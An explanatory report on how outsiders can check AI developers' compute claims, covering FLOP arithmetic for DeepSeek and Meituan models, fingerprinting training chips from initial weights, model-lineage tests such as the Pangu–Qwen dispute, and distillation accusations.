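The test cannot catch small lies. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as many tokens as it claimed in the hours it reported, each chip would have had to run at 685 trillion FLOP per second, or 35% of its 8-bit peak. That would be impressive for a mixture-of-experts model, but possible.

Now suppose DeepSeek reported the tokens correctly but used ten times as many GPU-hours as it said. Its chips would then have averaged 34 trillion FLOP per second, under 4% of even their 16-bit peak. It is hard to believe that a team that wrote its own low-level communication code used its hardware so inefficiently, which is a good reason to doubt that DeepSeek spent far more GPU-hours on those tokens than it reported.

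A developer could avoid that problem by understating the tokens and the hours by the same proportion. Halving both, for example, would leave the implied speed unchanged. To catch this, an investigator would need evidence from outside the developer's report, such as power records or logs of the run.

### Computing that the rule leaves out

The 6ND rule is least accurate for long texts, because attention relates each token to more of what came before. V3's context extension shows the size of the effect. DeepSeek ran 1,000 training steps on batches of 1,920 texts of 32K tokens, then another 1,000 on batches of 480 texts of 128K, for a total of about 126 billion tokens. By the rule, the reported 119,000 GPU-hours imply only 65 trillion FLOP per second per chip, about a fifth of the pre-training speed.

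Attention explains most of this difference. At 4,096 tokens, DeepSeek's count exceeds the rule's estimate by 28 billion operations per token. If that excess is all attention and grows in proportion to text length, it reaches about 220 billion at 32,000 tokens and 900 billion at 128,000. Including attention raises the implied speed to about 230 trillion. An investigator who applied the plain rule to this stage might wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had overstated its hours.

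The calculation leaves out some computing. If a developer abandons a run halfway, or returns to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and repeats part of the training, D does not include the discarded work. DeepSeek states that it never had to return to a checkpoint while training V3. The calculation also excludes earlier experiments, as does DeepSeek's cost figure.

A successful run can also include extra work. To save memory, DeepSeek discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them when needed. The chips performed those operations twice, but 6ND counts them once. Casper and colleagues object to accounting guidelines that let developers leave out recomputation and discarded branches, because a developer could use these exclusions to keep much of its work out of the count.

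They make a similar objection about synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. The rule includes the compute used to train on this text but not the compute used to write it, which is about two operations per active weight of the writing model for each token. For a trillion tokens from a model of V3's size, that is 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP, only about 2% of V3's pre-training. But the share grows with the size of the writing model and the amount of text the developer throws away, neither of which can be calculated from the finished model's size and token count.

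### Why reinforcement learning weakens the rule

In pre-training, the text already exists, and the model processes each token about as often as the reported count implies. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to generate its own training material by making many attempts at each problem, called rollouts. Suppose a developer generates ten answers of equal length and trains on only one. For each token kept, generation takes 20 operations per active weight and training takes another 6, for a total of 26. A published dataset size would include only the answers the developer kept.

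Epoch AI had to rely on uncertain assumptions to estimate the compute used to train R1-Zero, DeepSeek's experimental reasoning model. It multiplied 8,000 training steps by 1,024 questions per step, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer, which gives about 2 trillion tokens. It then assumed 8 operations per active weight per token instead of 6, because V3's attention roughly doubles the compute needed to generate text at that length. The result was 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $1 million if the chips were as efficient as in pre-training. Epoch AI took the numbers of questions and answers from DeepSeek's earlier work and warned that they were the largest source of uncertainty.

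DeepSeek later reported 512 answers per step, which would cut the estimate by a factor of 128 if the other assumptions were right. At the pre-training speed, the remaining work would take about 3,900 GPU-hours, but DeepSeek reported 101,000. The original estimate was about five times too high, and correcting only the number of answers would have made it about 25 times too low.

The most likely reason for the second error is that the chips ran far below their pre-training speed. Epoch AI had thought even 5% utilisation was unrealistically low for this stage, but DeepSeek's figures imply about 1% on the same basis. The gap would be smaller if answers were longer than 4,000 tokens. As Cunningham explains, generating text is often slow for its FLOP count because it depends more on how fast chips can move the model through memory than on how fast they can do arithmetic.

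Rollouts are also easier to overlook than pre-training. Separate copies of the model can write answers independently, so a developer can run those copies outside the cluster that updates the weights. An outsider who multiplied that cluster's chips by its running time would then miss the rollouts.

This hardly matters for V3, because its post-training was short. But 6ND applied to the pre-training tokens gives only a minimum for newer models that rely more on post-training.

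### Meituan's 50,000 domestic chips

In June 2026 the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan announced LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The company claimed it was China's first model with over a trillion parameters to be trained entirely on domestic hardware (Shen, *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips*, 2026). China Economic Review reported that the cluster had 50,000 processors (*China's Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips*, 2026). The claim mattered because US export controls are meant to slow Chinese developers by denying them the best chips. In November Meituan said again that it had used only domestic hardware, this time for the model's successor, LongCat-2.5 (Techkoll, *Meituan släpper öppna vikter till LongCat-2.5, tränad på kinesiska chip*, 2026).

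Cunningham tested the claim for LongCat-2.0 with the same rule. The model is a mixture of experts that uses between 33 billion and 56 billion parameters per token, and about 48 billion on average. Meituan reported more than 35 trillion training tokens:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion = 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about three times V3's pre-training compute and almost exactly at the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The sum leaves out post-training and part of the attention computation, so the true total is probably above the threshold.

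To convert FLOP to time, Cunningham needed to know which chips Meituan had used. Meituan had not named them, but it had disclosed that they had less memory than the H800's 80 GB. That excludes Huawei's Ascend 910C, with 128 GB, and the newer 950 series, but fits the older 910B, with 64 GB. According to Shen, Meituan also said it had used Huawei's communication library. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's account, mentions that online commenters took the library as a sign of the 910C. The memory limit makes the 910B a better guess, provided that Meituan described its chips correctly.

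Cunningham assumed 30% utilisation and allowed for failures, restarts and delays that would leave the cluster making progress only 40% to 75% of the time. The base estimate was 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. This agrees well with Tabbit's summary, which gives "more than a month" for the actual run.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the assumptions allow a wide range of durations. The range for lost time alone changes the duration by a factor of almost two. The 30% comes from a run that Huawei reported on about 6,000 of its own processors, and a cluster eight times as large may well be less efficient. Meituan has not published its utilisation or failure rate, so outsiders cannot replace these assumptions with measurements.

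The claim is feasible mainly because it requires only a modest speed from each chip. If 50,000 accelerators took 30 days, each averaged about 78 trillion FLOP per second, less than a quarter of the speed of DeepSeek's H800s. Cunningham concluded that Meituan's account was technically feasible and internally consistent, but that outsiders could not verify its report that the run had no serious interruptions.

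The calculation does not rule out Nvidia chips either. At the speed V3 achieved, 10,000 H800s could have done the same work in 34 days, using about 8 million chip-hours instead of Cunningham's 41 million. Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, gives the chip time only as "millions of accelerator-hours", which is too vague to distinguish between the two figures.

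## Identifying the training chips from the published weights

Arithmetic can show which types of chip were fast enough for a training run, but there are usually several. The published weights can sometimes narrow the choice, because the chip that generates a model's random starting values affects how those values are arranged. In November 2026 Unemployment Labs, a non-profit group led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, used this effect to examine Chinese open-weight models. Its report, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, links six models from four companies to Blackwell, the Nvidia chip generation after Hopper. Exporting Blackwell chips to China requires a US licence, and there are no reports that anyone has received one.

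The same analysis links DeepSeek-V3 to Hopper chips. This is consistent with DeepSeek's account but doesn't settle the dispute about it, because the H800 and the H100 leave identical traces.

### How the starting weights depend on the chip

Before training begins, developers normally give each weight a random starting value, a step called initialisation. These values come from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is determined by one number, the seed. Anyone with the seed and the same settings can reproduce the values. PyTorch, a widely used software library for training neural networks, uses a generator called Philox.

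A GPU fills billions of weights quickly by dividing the work among many parallel workers, or threads. The seed gives each thread its own fixed list of numbers. The threads fill the first stretch of positions with the first number from each list, the next stretch with the second, and so on. Using more threads leaves the existing lists unchanged but changes where their numbers go. In the table below, B2 is the second number on thread B's list.

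| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |

The two rows agree only in the first three positions. On a real GPU, the number of threads depends on the number of processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors (the 132 processing blocks that DeepSeek described in its chips). *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026), an explainer on the technology site Pickuma, gives DePue's reported figure of 2,048 threads per core if the array of weights is large enough.

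| Chip | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 |

Suppose a 132-core chip and a 148-core chip each use the same seed to fill an array of 2,048 × 7,168 weights, the size of one expert matrix in V3. The first 270,336 values, or 1.8% of the array, would be the same on both chips, and the rest would differ.

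Training then changes nearly all of these values. A few weights barely move, such as those for words that never appear in the training data. The rest may end up far from where they began, but training adds many small changes to each weight, so the starting value remains part of the final sum. Many training recipes also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which makes the starting part smaller without altering its pattern.

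### Searching for the seed and the core count

Outsiders don't know which seed a developer used, so DePue's group had to find it together with the core count. The search had five steps:

1. Recover traces of the starting values from the published weights.
2. Pick a seed and a layout, meaning a way of arranging the numbers, and generate the starting weights they would have produced.
3. Measure how well the generated numbers match the traces.
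4. Repeat this across about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout, and keep the best match.
5. Test the winning combination, without adjusting it, on weights that played no part in the search.

The last step guards against chance matches. Someone who tries trillions of combinations will find a few that fit one set of weights by accident, but these should not fit another set. Because the final test involves only one combination, a much lower score is enough to be convincing.

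A guess with the right seed but the wrong core count would match only the beginning of each array, so the search can identify the core count and distinguish 148 cores from 152.

Philox is an ordinary algorithm, so software on any computer can compute the numbers a Blackwell chip would have produced. However, the software could arrange them differently from the real chip. For two of the six models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the analysts also confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips.

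### How a faint match becomes decisive

The strength of a match can be expressed as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is zero when two lists are unrelated. In practice, two unrelated lists almost never have a correlation of exactly zero. For lists of n numbers, chance typically produces a correlation of about 1/√n in one direction or the other. This typical size is one sigma, or standard deviation, and a match's score is the number of sigmas it reaches:

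score in sigma = correlation × √n

The table shows the score for a correlation of 0.001, at which a weight's starting value accounts for a millionth of the variation in its final value.

| Weights compared | Correlation expected by chance (1 sigma) | Score of a correlation of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 sigma |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 1 sigma |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 10 sigma |
| 1 billion | 0.00003 | 32 sigma |

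With 10,000 weights, nobody could distinguish this trace from noise, but with a billion, it is 32 times the size that chance would typically produce. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights, so a trace too small to see in any single weight can be unmistakable across all of them.

When a search tries many combinations, a match needs a higher score to count as evidence, because the best of many random scores will be high. Unemployment Labs expects the strongest chance match among 6 trillion combinations to reach about 8 sigma. A standard approximation for the largest of N random scores, √(2 ln N), gives 7.7, so that figure is about right.

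The six models' best scores range from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test reported reaches 20 sigma. If a test covered a billion weights, 49 sigma would correspond to a correlation of 0.0015, and 1,385 sigma to 0.044. Even with 6 trillion attempts, the probability of getting at least one 20-sigma match by chance is less than 1 in 10^75.

The strong patterns in trained weights shouldn't produce false matches, because the numbers from a wrong seed are unrelated to any pattern that training creates. The scores therefore rule out coincidence, but not other causes of the same arrangement, such as a different chip running the same number of threads.

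### The models that match Blackwell

The four companies all appear to have moved from Hopper to Blackwell within a few months of one another.

| Developer | Latest listed model that matches Hopper | Models that match Blackwell | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (April 2026) | 148 |
| | | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 152 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 152 |
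| | | Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | 152 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026) | 148 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 152 |

DeepSeek released its two V4 models in the same month, but they match different core counts. If the readings are right, the company had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell system.

Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot posted six weeks before K3, carries traces of both chip generations. Most of it is built on the Hopper-era weights, but a small part matches the 148-core Blackwell chips. A likely explanation is that Moonshot added a new component to an old model and initialised it on newer hardware. A model can therefore carry traces of more than one chip, each in the part created on that chip.

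The six models may come from only five sets of initial random weights, since Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with further post-training. Ling-3.1-flash matches a different chip generation from Ling-3.0-flash, so Ant Group apparently trained it from new random weights, even though its name suggests a minor update.

Other Chinese developers showed no such change. The newest models that the group could analyse from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper.

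The analysts found no Nvidia trace in Meituan's LongCat-2.0. That fits Meituan's claim to have used only domestic chips, and it is useful evidence because arithmetic could not rule out Nvidia hardware. But it is weaker evidence than a positive match, because a trace might have been too faint to recover, and a developer could deliberately avoid leaving one.

The Hopper results are consistent with the developers' own reports that DeepSeek used H800s for V3 and Moonshot used them for Kimi K2 and K2.5. US officials and press reports had already alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot were using Blackwell for the newer models, but they published no technical evidence, whereas the weights provide evidence that others can examine.

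### Testing the method on known cases

Unemployment Labs tested its method on 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware, and the result agreed with the developer's statement every time. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Its technical report lists the GB200 for one phase of training, and its weights match the GB200's 152 cores.

A perfect score on 24 cases is good evidence, but it doesn't rule out occasional errors. A method that is wrong 10% of the time would still get all 24 right about 8% of the time. A test set made up mostly of Hopper models would also provide little evidence about how often the method misidentifies Blackwell, which would be the most damaging error here.

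The main alternative explanation is that the arrangements came from chips made by AMD, Nvidia's American competitor. AMD's MI300X can be configured to use 148 or 152 of its processing units, and the analysts confirmed that it then produces the same arrangements as the Blackwell chips. To tell the two makers' chips apart, they used a calculation that gives slightly different results on each. Owen reports that the results differed for 377 values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The published weights matched Nvidia's result for 363 of these values, AMD's for none, and neither for the other 14.

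This test ruled out AMD chips for V4-Flash but was inconclusive for the other five models. It probably needs weights that have stayed almost exactly at their starting values, and a model may have few of those. The group still considers AMD very unlikely for the other five, because four companies would have had to independently configure entire clusters in an unusual way, and all of them would have had to choose one of Blackwell's two core counts. The United States also restricts exports of AMD's MI300X to China, so training on it would still raise export-control questions.

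All of these checks come from the group that made the claim. As of early December 2026, no one else appears to have published a replication, although the models' weights are public. Replication should take far less compute than the original search, because someone with the recovered seed and layout needs to test only one combination per model.

Three weeks after the analysis appeared, Nvidia's chief executive told the US Senate Banking Committee that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). This could be true even if all six Blackwell readings are correct, because a customer could have deceived Nvidia, or the Chinese developers could have used chips that never entered China.

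### From the starting weights to the training run

The trace identifies the chip that created the starting weights. That the same chips then trained the model is an inference, since a developer could in principle initialise a model on one system and train it on another. If DeepSeek had initialised V4 on Blackwell chips and then trained it on Huawei's, the core count recovered from the weights would be the same as if it had used Blackwell chips for both.

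Initialisation is a tiny part of the work, since it takes one random number per weight, while pre-training takes six operations per active weight for each of trillions of tokens. A few chips could do the initialisation, so the trace does not even show that a developer had access to a large number of chips.

Still, initialisation and training probably usually happen on the same hardware. Training software normally creates the weights at the start of a run, on the machines that will do the training, and using a different type of chip would be extra work for no obvious benefit. The 24 known cases support this, since the starting weights matched the developer's stated training hardware each time. However, these developers chose to disclose their hardware, and a company with something to hide might behave differently.

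Unemployment Labs isn't entirely consistent on this point. Its summary says the fingerprint supports but doesn't prove the inference that the models were trained on Blackwell chips, while its list of findings says the six models read as "Blackwell-trained". Owen notes that the news site TechCrunch went further and reported that the developers had trained the models on the restricted chips.

The trace also doesn't show which chips were used for later training. DeepSeek built R1 on V3-Base, so R1's weights should carry V3's trace whichever chips did the reinforcement learning. This method therefore can't verify DeepSeek's statement that it used 512 H800s for R1. The problem grows as developers use more of their compute for post-training, because a model that started on Hopper could go through months of reinforcement learning on Blackwell and still match Hopper.

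The weights also can't show where the chips were or who owned them. A Chinese company can rent Blackwell systems in data centres outside China, and a rented chip produces the same numbers as a smuggled one. In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of chips that had been dismantled abroad and brought into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). A Blackwell match for V4 makes it more likely that DeepSeek had access to such chips, but it doesn't establish a breach of export law because it can't show whether they entered China.

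### Estimating the size of the clusters

The trace doesn't show how many chips a developer used. To estimate the number, Unemployment Labs assumed that each model was trained on the type of chip that initialised it and used the 6ND rule to estimate the training FLOP. It divided that figure by the speed of one chip at 35% utilisation and by a run of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. It also estimated a price of roughly $70,000 per chip from a Wall Street Journal report on about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. The last column below multiplies the best estimates of chip numbers by that price.

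| Model | Best estimate of Blackwell chips | Range | Purchase price at $70,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | $70 million–$105 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | $140 million–$175 million |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 | $140 million–$210 million |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 | $35 million–$42 million |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 | $77 million–$116 million |

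The top of each range is between 8 and 18 times the bottom. Owen says the group is not confident in the numbers. Nobody outside the companies knows how long the runs lasted, and halving the assumed duration doubles the estimated number of chips.

As a check, the group applied the same arithmetic to V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, compared with the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. This suggests that the arithmetic works when the length of the training run is known, but for the newer models the length is a guess. DeepSeek's own figures imply that V3 ran at 35% of its chips' 16-bit peak, the same percentage that the group assumed. At that speed, V3's pre-training takes about 110,000 chip-days, which means 2,000 to 2,500 chips if the run lasted 44 to 55 days, a length that fits DeepSeek's schedule, but only 1,200 to 1,800 if it lasted two to three months.

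Together, the five clusters would cost roughly $460 million to $650 million to buy. This is the price of the hardware, not the cost of the training runs. Unemployment Labs also thinks the laboratories have probably spent billions of dollars in total on export-controlled GPUs. That may be true, but it depends on assumptions about experiments, other projects and serving users, and the weights provide no evidence about these.

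### Why the method cannot settle the V3 dispute

V3's match with Hopper counts against any suggestion that DeepSeek created the model on Nvidia's older A100s, which have 108 cores, and it agrees with the 132 cores described in the company's technical report. But the match can't show whether DeepSeek used H800s or H100s, which is the disputed question, because both have 132 cores. They differ in the speed of the links between chips, which doesn't affect how a single chip arranges random numbers.

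More computation or a longer search would not distinguish the H800 from the H100, because the two chips produce the same results. The test that separated AMD chips from Nvidia chips probably wouldn't either, because it depends on small differences in how each maker's chips calculate, and the H800 and H100 share the same basic design.

The same uncertainty affects every Hopper match, including those for models released in 2026, and the export rules differ between the chips. The US barred sales of the H100 to China but at first allowed the H800, and China Money Network reports that the US government loosened restrictions on the H200 in 2026 in return for 25% of sales. A match with 132 cores could therefore indicate a lawful purchase or a serious violation. The Blackwell matches are more useful to an export official because all the Blackwell chips on the group's list require a licence.

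### Traces in a model's outputs

Hardware can also leave traces when a model is in use. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions can change the answer. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each result is rounded down. Adding the two small numbers first and then adding their sum to 1.00 gives 1.01. Different chips and programs add numbers in different orders, which produces tiny differences in a model's internal values and sometimes in its output.

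These differences are mostly repeatable, although they look like noise. In experiments with dozens of setups, rerunning a model with the same hardware and settings nearly always reproduced the results down to the last bit, while many changes of setup altered them consistently. An investigator with the same model, input and type of chip could therefore check whether a company had produced an output the way it claimed.

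Some changes leave no trace, such as a change in the number of prompts a chip reads at once. If the investigator has a different type of chip, the differences between the chips also hide small effects, such as those from a change in the order of addition. Larger changes, such as a different method of calculating attention, remain visible.

Such a test could help establish which chips a company uses to serve its customers, but those may not be the chips used to train the model. The weights are better evidence of the training chips. The seed recovered from the weights may also show how models are related, since two models with the same seed, such as Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, may share an ancestor.

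## Finding the earlier models a model was built from

A model's compute history should include the earlier models it was built from, because a model that starts from another model's weights or learns from its answers benefits from computation that the new model's own compute figure omits.

Suppose one company trains a model with 10 billion active weights on 10 trillion tokens. A second company downloads the finished weights and trains them on another 1 trillion tokens. The table's estimates use the 6ND rule, the speed of DeepSeek's chips during V3's pre-training, and the rent of $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed.

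| | FLOP | Rental value |
|---|---|---|
| First company's training | 6.0 × 10^23 | $970,000 |
| Second company's training | 0.6 × 10^23 | $97,000 |
| Total behind the second model | 6.6 × 10^23 | $1,067,000 |

The second company can truthfully report $97,000, but building the same model from scratch would cost eleven times as much. DeepSeek's $294,000 figure for R1 also leaves out the cost of the base model, though DeepSeek did name that model. Many developers do not disclose which model they started from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parent, and the site does not verify the parents that developers do list.

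### Comparing weights

The simplest test is to calculate the cosine similarity between two models' weights. The result is 1 if the two lists of weights point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Fine-tuning barely changes this direction, so the test can still match a fine-tuned model to its original. When Bin Adil and Aamir tested a compressed copy of Mistral 7B, it scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

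A developer who wants to hide a copy can defeat this test by reordering the units inside a layer and adjusting the neighbouring layers to match. This moves the weights to new places but leaves the model's answers the same. Investigators therefore also compare properties that reordering doesn't change, such as the spread of the weights in each layer and the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool combines several such tests, and they treat a low direct match alongside a high singular-value match as suspicious in itself.

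Two companies that follow the same published recipe might produce similar models without any copying. The random values a model's weights start with can help distinguish such cases from copying. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that untrained models given random text each strongly favour certain tokens. With one random seed, a model of 1.2 billion weights predicted the same token up to 6% of the time, from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and changing the seed changed which token it favoured. These biases persist through training, and the paper's method, SeedPrint, uses them to tell apart models that differ only in their starting values.

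Interpreting a similarity score requires knowing how unrelated models score. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) measured this with a test that correlates how the overall magnitude of two models' weights changes from layer to layer. Unrelated pairs averaged 0.31. Pairs from the same series but of different sizes, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, averaged 0.65 and never exceeded 0.93. Pairs that shared a base model all scored at least 0.997.

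The gap between the two groups' scores is clear, but the pairs with a shared base differed only in their post-training. A developer who continued pre-training for trillions of tokens might produce a score inside the gap, and this case matters most for verifying compute.

Chen and colleagues also tried to measure how far a model had moved from its base by comparing the main directions of its weight matrices with those of the base. When they increased the fine-tuning data tenfold, the similarity score fell from 0.976 to 0.889. But the official post-trained versions of Qwen and Llama models scored from 0.18 to 0.82 against their bases, so nobody could convert a score into an amount of compute.

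Large searches need a very low rate of false matches. Bin Adil and Aamir compared 15 real models with 8 possible parents. Their tool found all 13 true relationships and produced no false matches among the other 107 pairs. That result is still compatible with a true error rate of almost 3%. The tool's reference database holds 37 base models, so at that rate a scan would produce about one false match on average.

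### Cisco's study of Nemotron and Qwen

The networking and security company Cisco used base rates to test whether a model's ancestry can still be detected after another company retrains and renames it. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied Nvidia's Nemotron models, which are convenient because Nvidia documents what each one was built from. Some were built from Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from Nvidia's own base models.

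The study used two tests. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit compared the weights of 184 models. VAIL, the company that employs two of the authors, compared the behaviour of 1,159 models by running each on the same text and summarising the scores it gave to possible next tokens. For every Nemotron model, the researchers counted the Qwen models among its nearest neighbours, using 15 neighbours for Cisco's test and 100 for VAIL's. If ancestry left no trace, Qwen's share of these neighbours should have been close to its share of the whole catalogue.

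| Nemotron models that started from | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia's own base models | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both tests put the three groups in the order the documentation predicts. When the researchers shuffled the models among the groups 100,000 times, at most one shuffle produced an equally strong ordering.

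This result applies to groups of models and is much weaker for a single model. A share of 20.9% means about three Qwen models among 15 neighbours, when chance would give about two. Individual shares ranged from 7% to 33% both for the Qwen-based models and for those built on Nvidia's own weights, so an investigator could not have told from a model's share alone which group it came from. Across all 37 Nemotron models in Cisco's catalogue, the excess of Qwen neighbours was small enough that it might have been due to chance.

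Chang and colleagues describe their results as agreeing with documented lineage, "not an independent reconstruction of causal training history", and note that shared designs, tokenizers, data or teachers can also make models similar. The group labels came from Nvidia's documents, so the study could not have uncovered a parent that Nvidia had left out.

The authors also have a commercial interest, since both tools belong to their employers. Cisco promotes its kit by warning that a model described as "trained from scratch" may be a modified copy of another. The warning is reasonable, but an outside group's test of the kit on undisclosed cases would be better evidence that it can detect such copies.

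### The claim that Huawei's Pangu came from Qwen

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture of experts with 72 billion weights, on 30 June 2025. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper claiming, based on a lineage test, that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by "upcycling". Upcycling means copying a dense model's weights into a mixture of experts and continuing the training.

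Huawei denied the copying claim and called Pangu the first large-scale model built entirely on its own Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). If Pangu was built from Alibaba's Qwen, Alibaba did part of the computing, and Pangu is weaker evidence of what Ascend chips can do.

HonestAGI's test, described by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, is simple enough to run on a pair of downloaded models:

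1. Take the four weight matrices that make up the attention mechanism in each layer.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of each matrix, a measure of how widely its weights spread.
3. Plot each type of matrix across the layers, which gives four curves per model.
4. Rescale the curves so that only their shapes matter, and correlate each with the other model's.

The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models that Yoon and colleagues compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. They also examined a model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller Qwen, and its curves stayed close to the smaller model's.

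Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The accusers had also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code, according to *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (TMTPost, 2025). The lab replied that it had reused parts of other models' open-source code and marked them as the licences required (Zhang, 2025, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). This explains the notice, since a developer can reuse code without reusing weights, but it does not explain the correlation.

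Critics on Chinese developer forums argued that standard deviations are too crude to show copying. HonestAGI's analysis soon disappeared from GitHub, but according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, the Wayback Machine had kept a copy.

Chen and colleagues later reported results that support the critics. They applied the same measure to their 27 pairs of unrelated models, and five pairs scored above 0.927, the score for Pangu and Qwen. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which come from different companies, scored 0.952. If that rate held for Pangu, comparing it with ten unrelated models would produce about two matches as strong as the one with Qwen.

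It may not hold, because the 27 pairs come from only eight models, all with roughly 6 to 8 billion weights, and models of similar size may have similar curves. Yoon and colleagues used a more varied set and rarely saw scores above 0.8. The known derivatives in Chen and colleagues' study scored at least 0.997 on this measure, well above Pangu's 0.927, but they had been through post-training only. Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, which would give copied weights far more opportunity to change. Pangu's score is therefore consistent with either a heavily retrained copy or an unrelated model.

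Another test that Chen and colleagues ran would probably be more informative, because it matches up the layers of two models and compares the attention matrices directly. Every unrelated pair scored below 0.01. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8×7B, a dense model and a mixture of experts from the same company, scored 0.67, while no other pair of different-sized models from one series scored above 0.09. Chen and colleagues did not run this test on Pangu, but a score anywhere near 0.67 would be hard for Huawei to explain as coincidence.

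### Learning from another model's answers

These tests may not be able to detect distillation. A student model that starts from its own random values and trains on a teacher's text never contains the teacher's weights, and Bin Adil and Aamir call distillation "invisible to weight forensics by construction". Nvidia, for example, built AceReason-Nemotron-7B from a model that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen weights on R1's answers. Comparing weights could reveal that Nvidia's model was built from Alibaba's Qwen, but not that R1's answers were used to train it.

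Similar behaviour is ambiguous evidence that one model was built from another. In the Cisco study, the Nemotron models built on Nvidia's own weights had more Qwen neighbours than expected in the behaviour test but not in the weights test. Nvidia has documented using Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain the difference. Chang and colleagues could not rule out other causes, including the different make-up of the two catalogues.

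The best evidence of distillation in V3 is DeepSeek's own disclosure that an internal R1 model supplied some of the post-training answers. R1 answered the mathematics, coding and logic problems in a fine-tuning set of 1.5 million examples, and DeepSeek filtered its answers because they tended to be too long and badly formatted. DeepSeek measured the benefit of distillation on the earlier DeepSeek-V2.5, whose score on the MATH-500 test rose from 74.6 to 83.2.

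Whether DeepSeek also learned from American models is disputed. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but gave no details. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had accessed its models through third-party services that hid the source of the requests.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published the same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses and details of the requests. It also said that some prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning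 behind an answer, which is useful for training a reasoning model.

DeepSeek had addressed the issue in September 2025, when its R1 paper appeared in Nature. In the supplement, DeepSeek said that V3-Base's pre-training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books and that it had not deliberately added synthetic data. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek also told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. These statements came before Anthropic's accusation and do not answer it, but Anthropic did not tie the 150,000 exchanges to V3 or R1.

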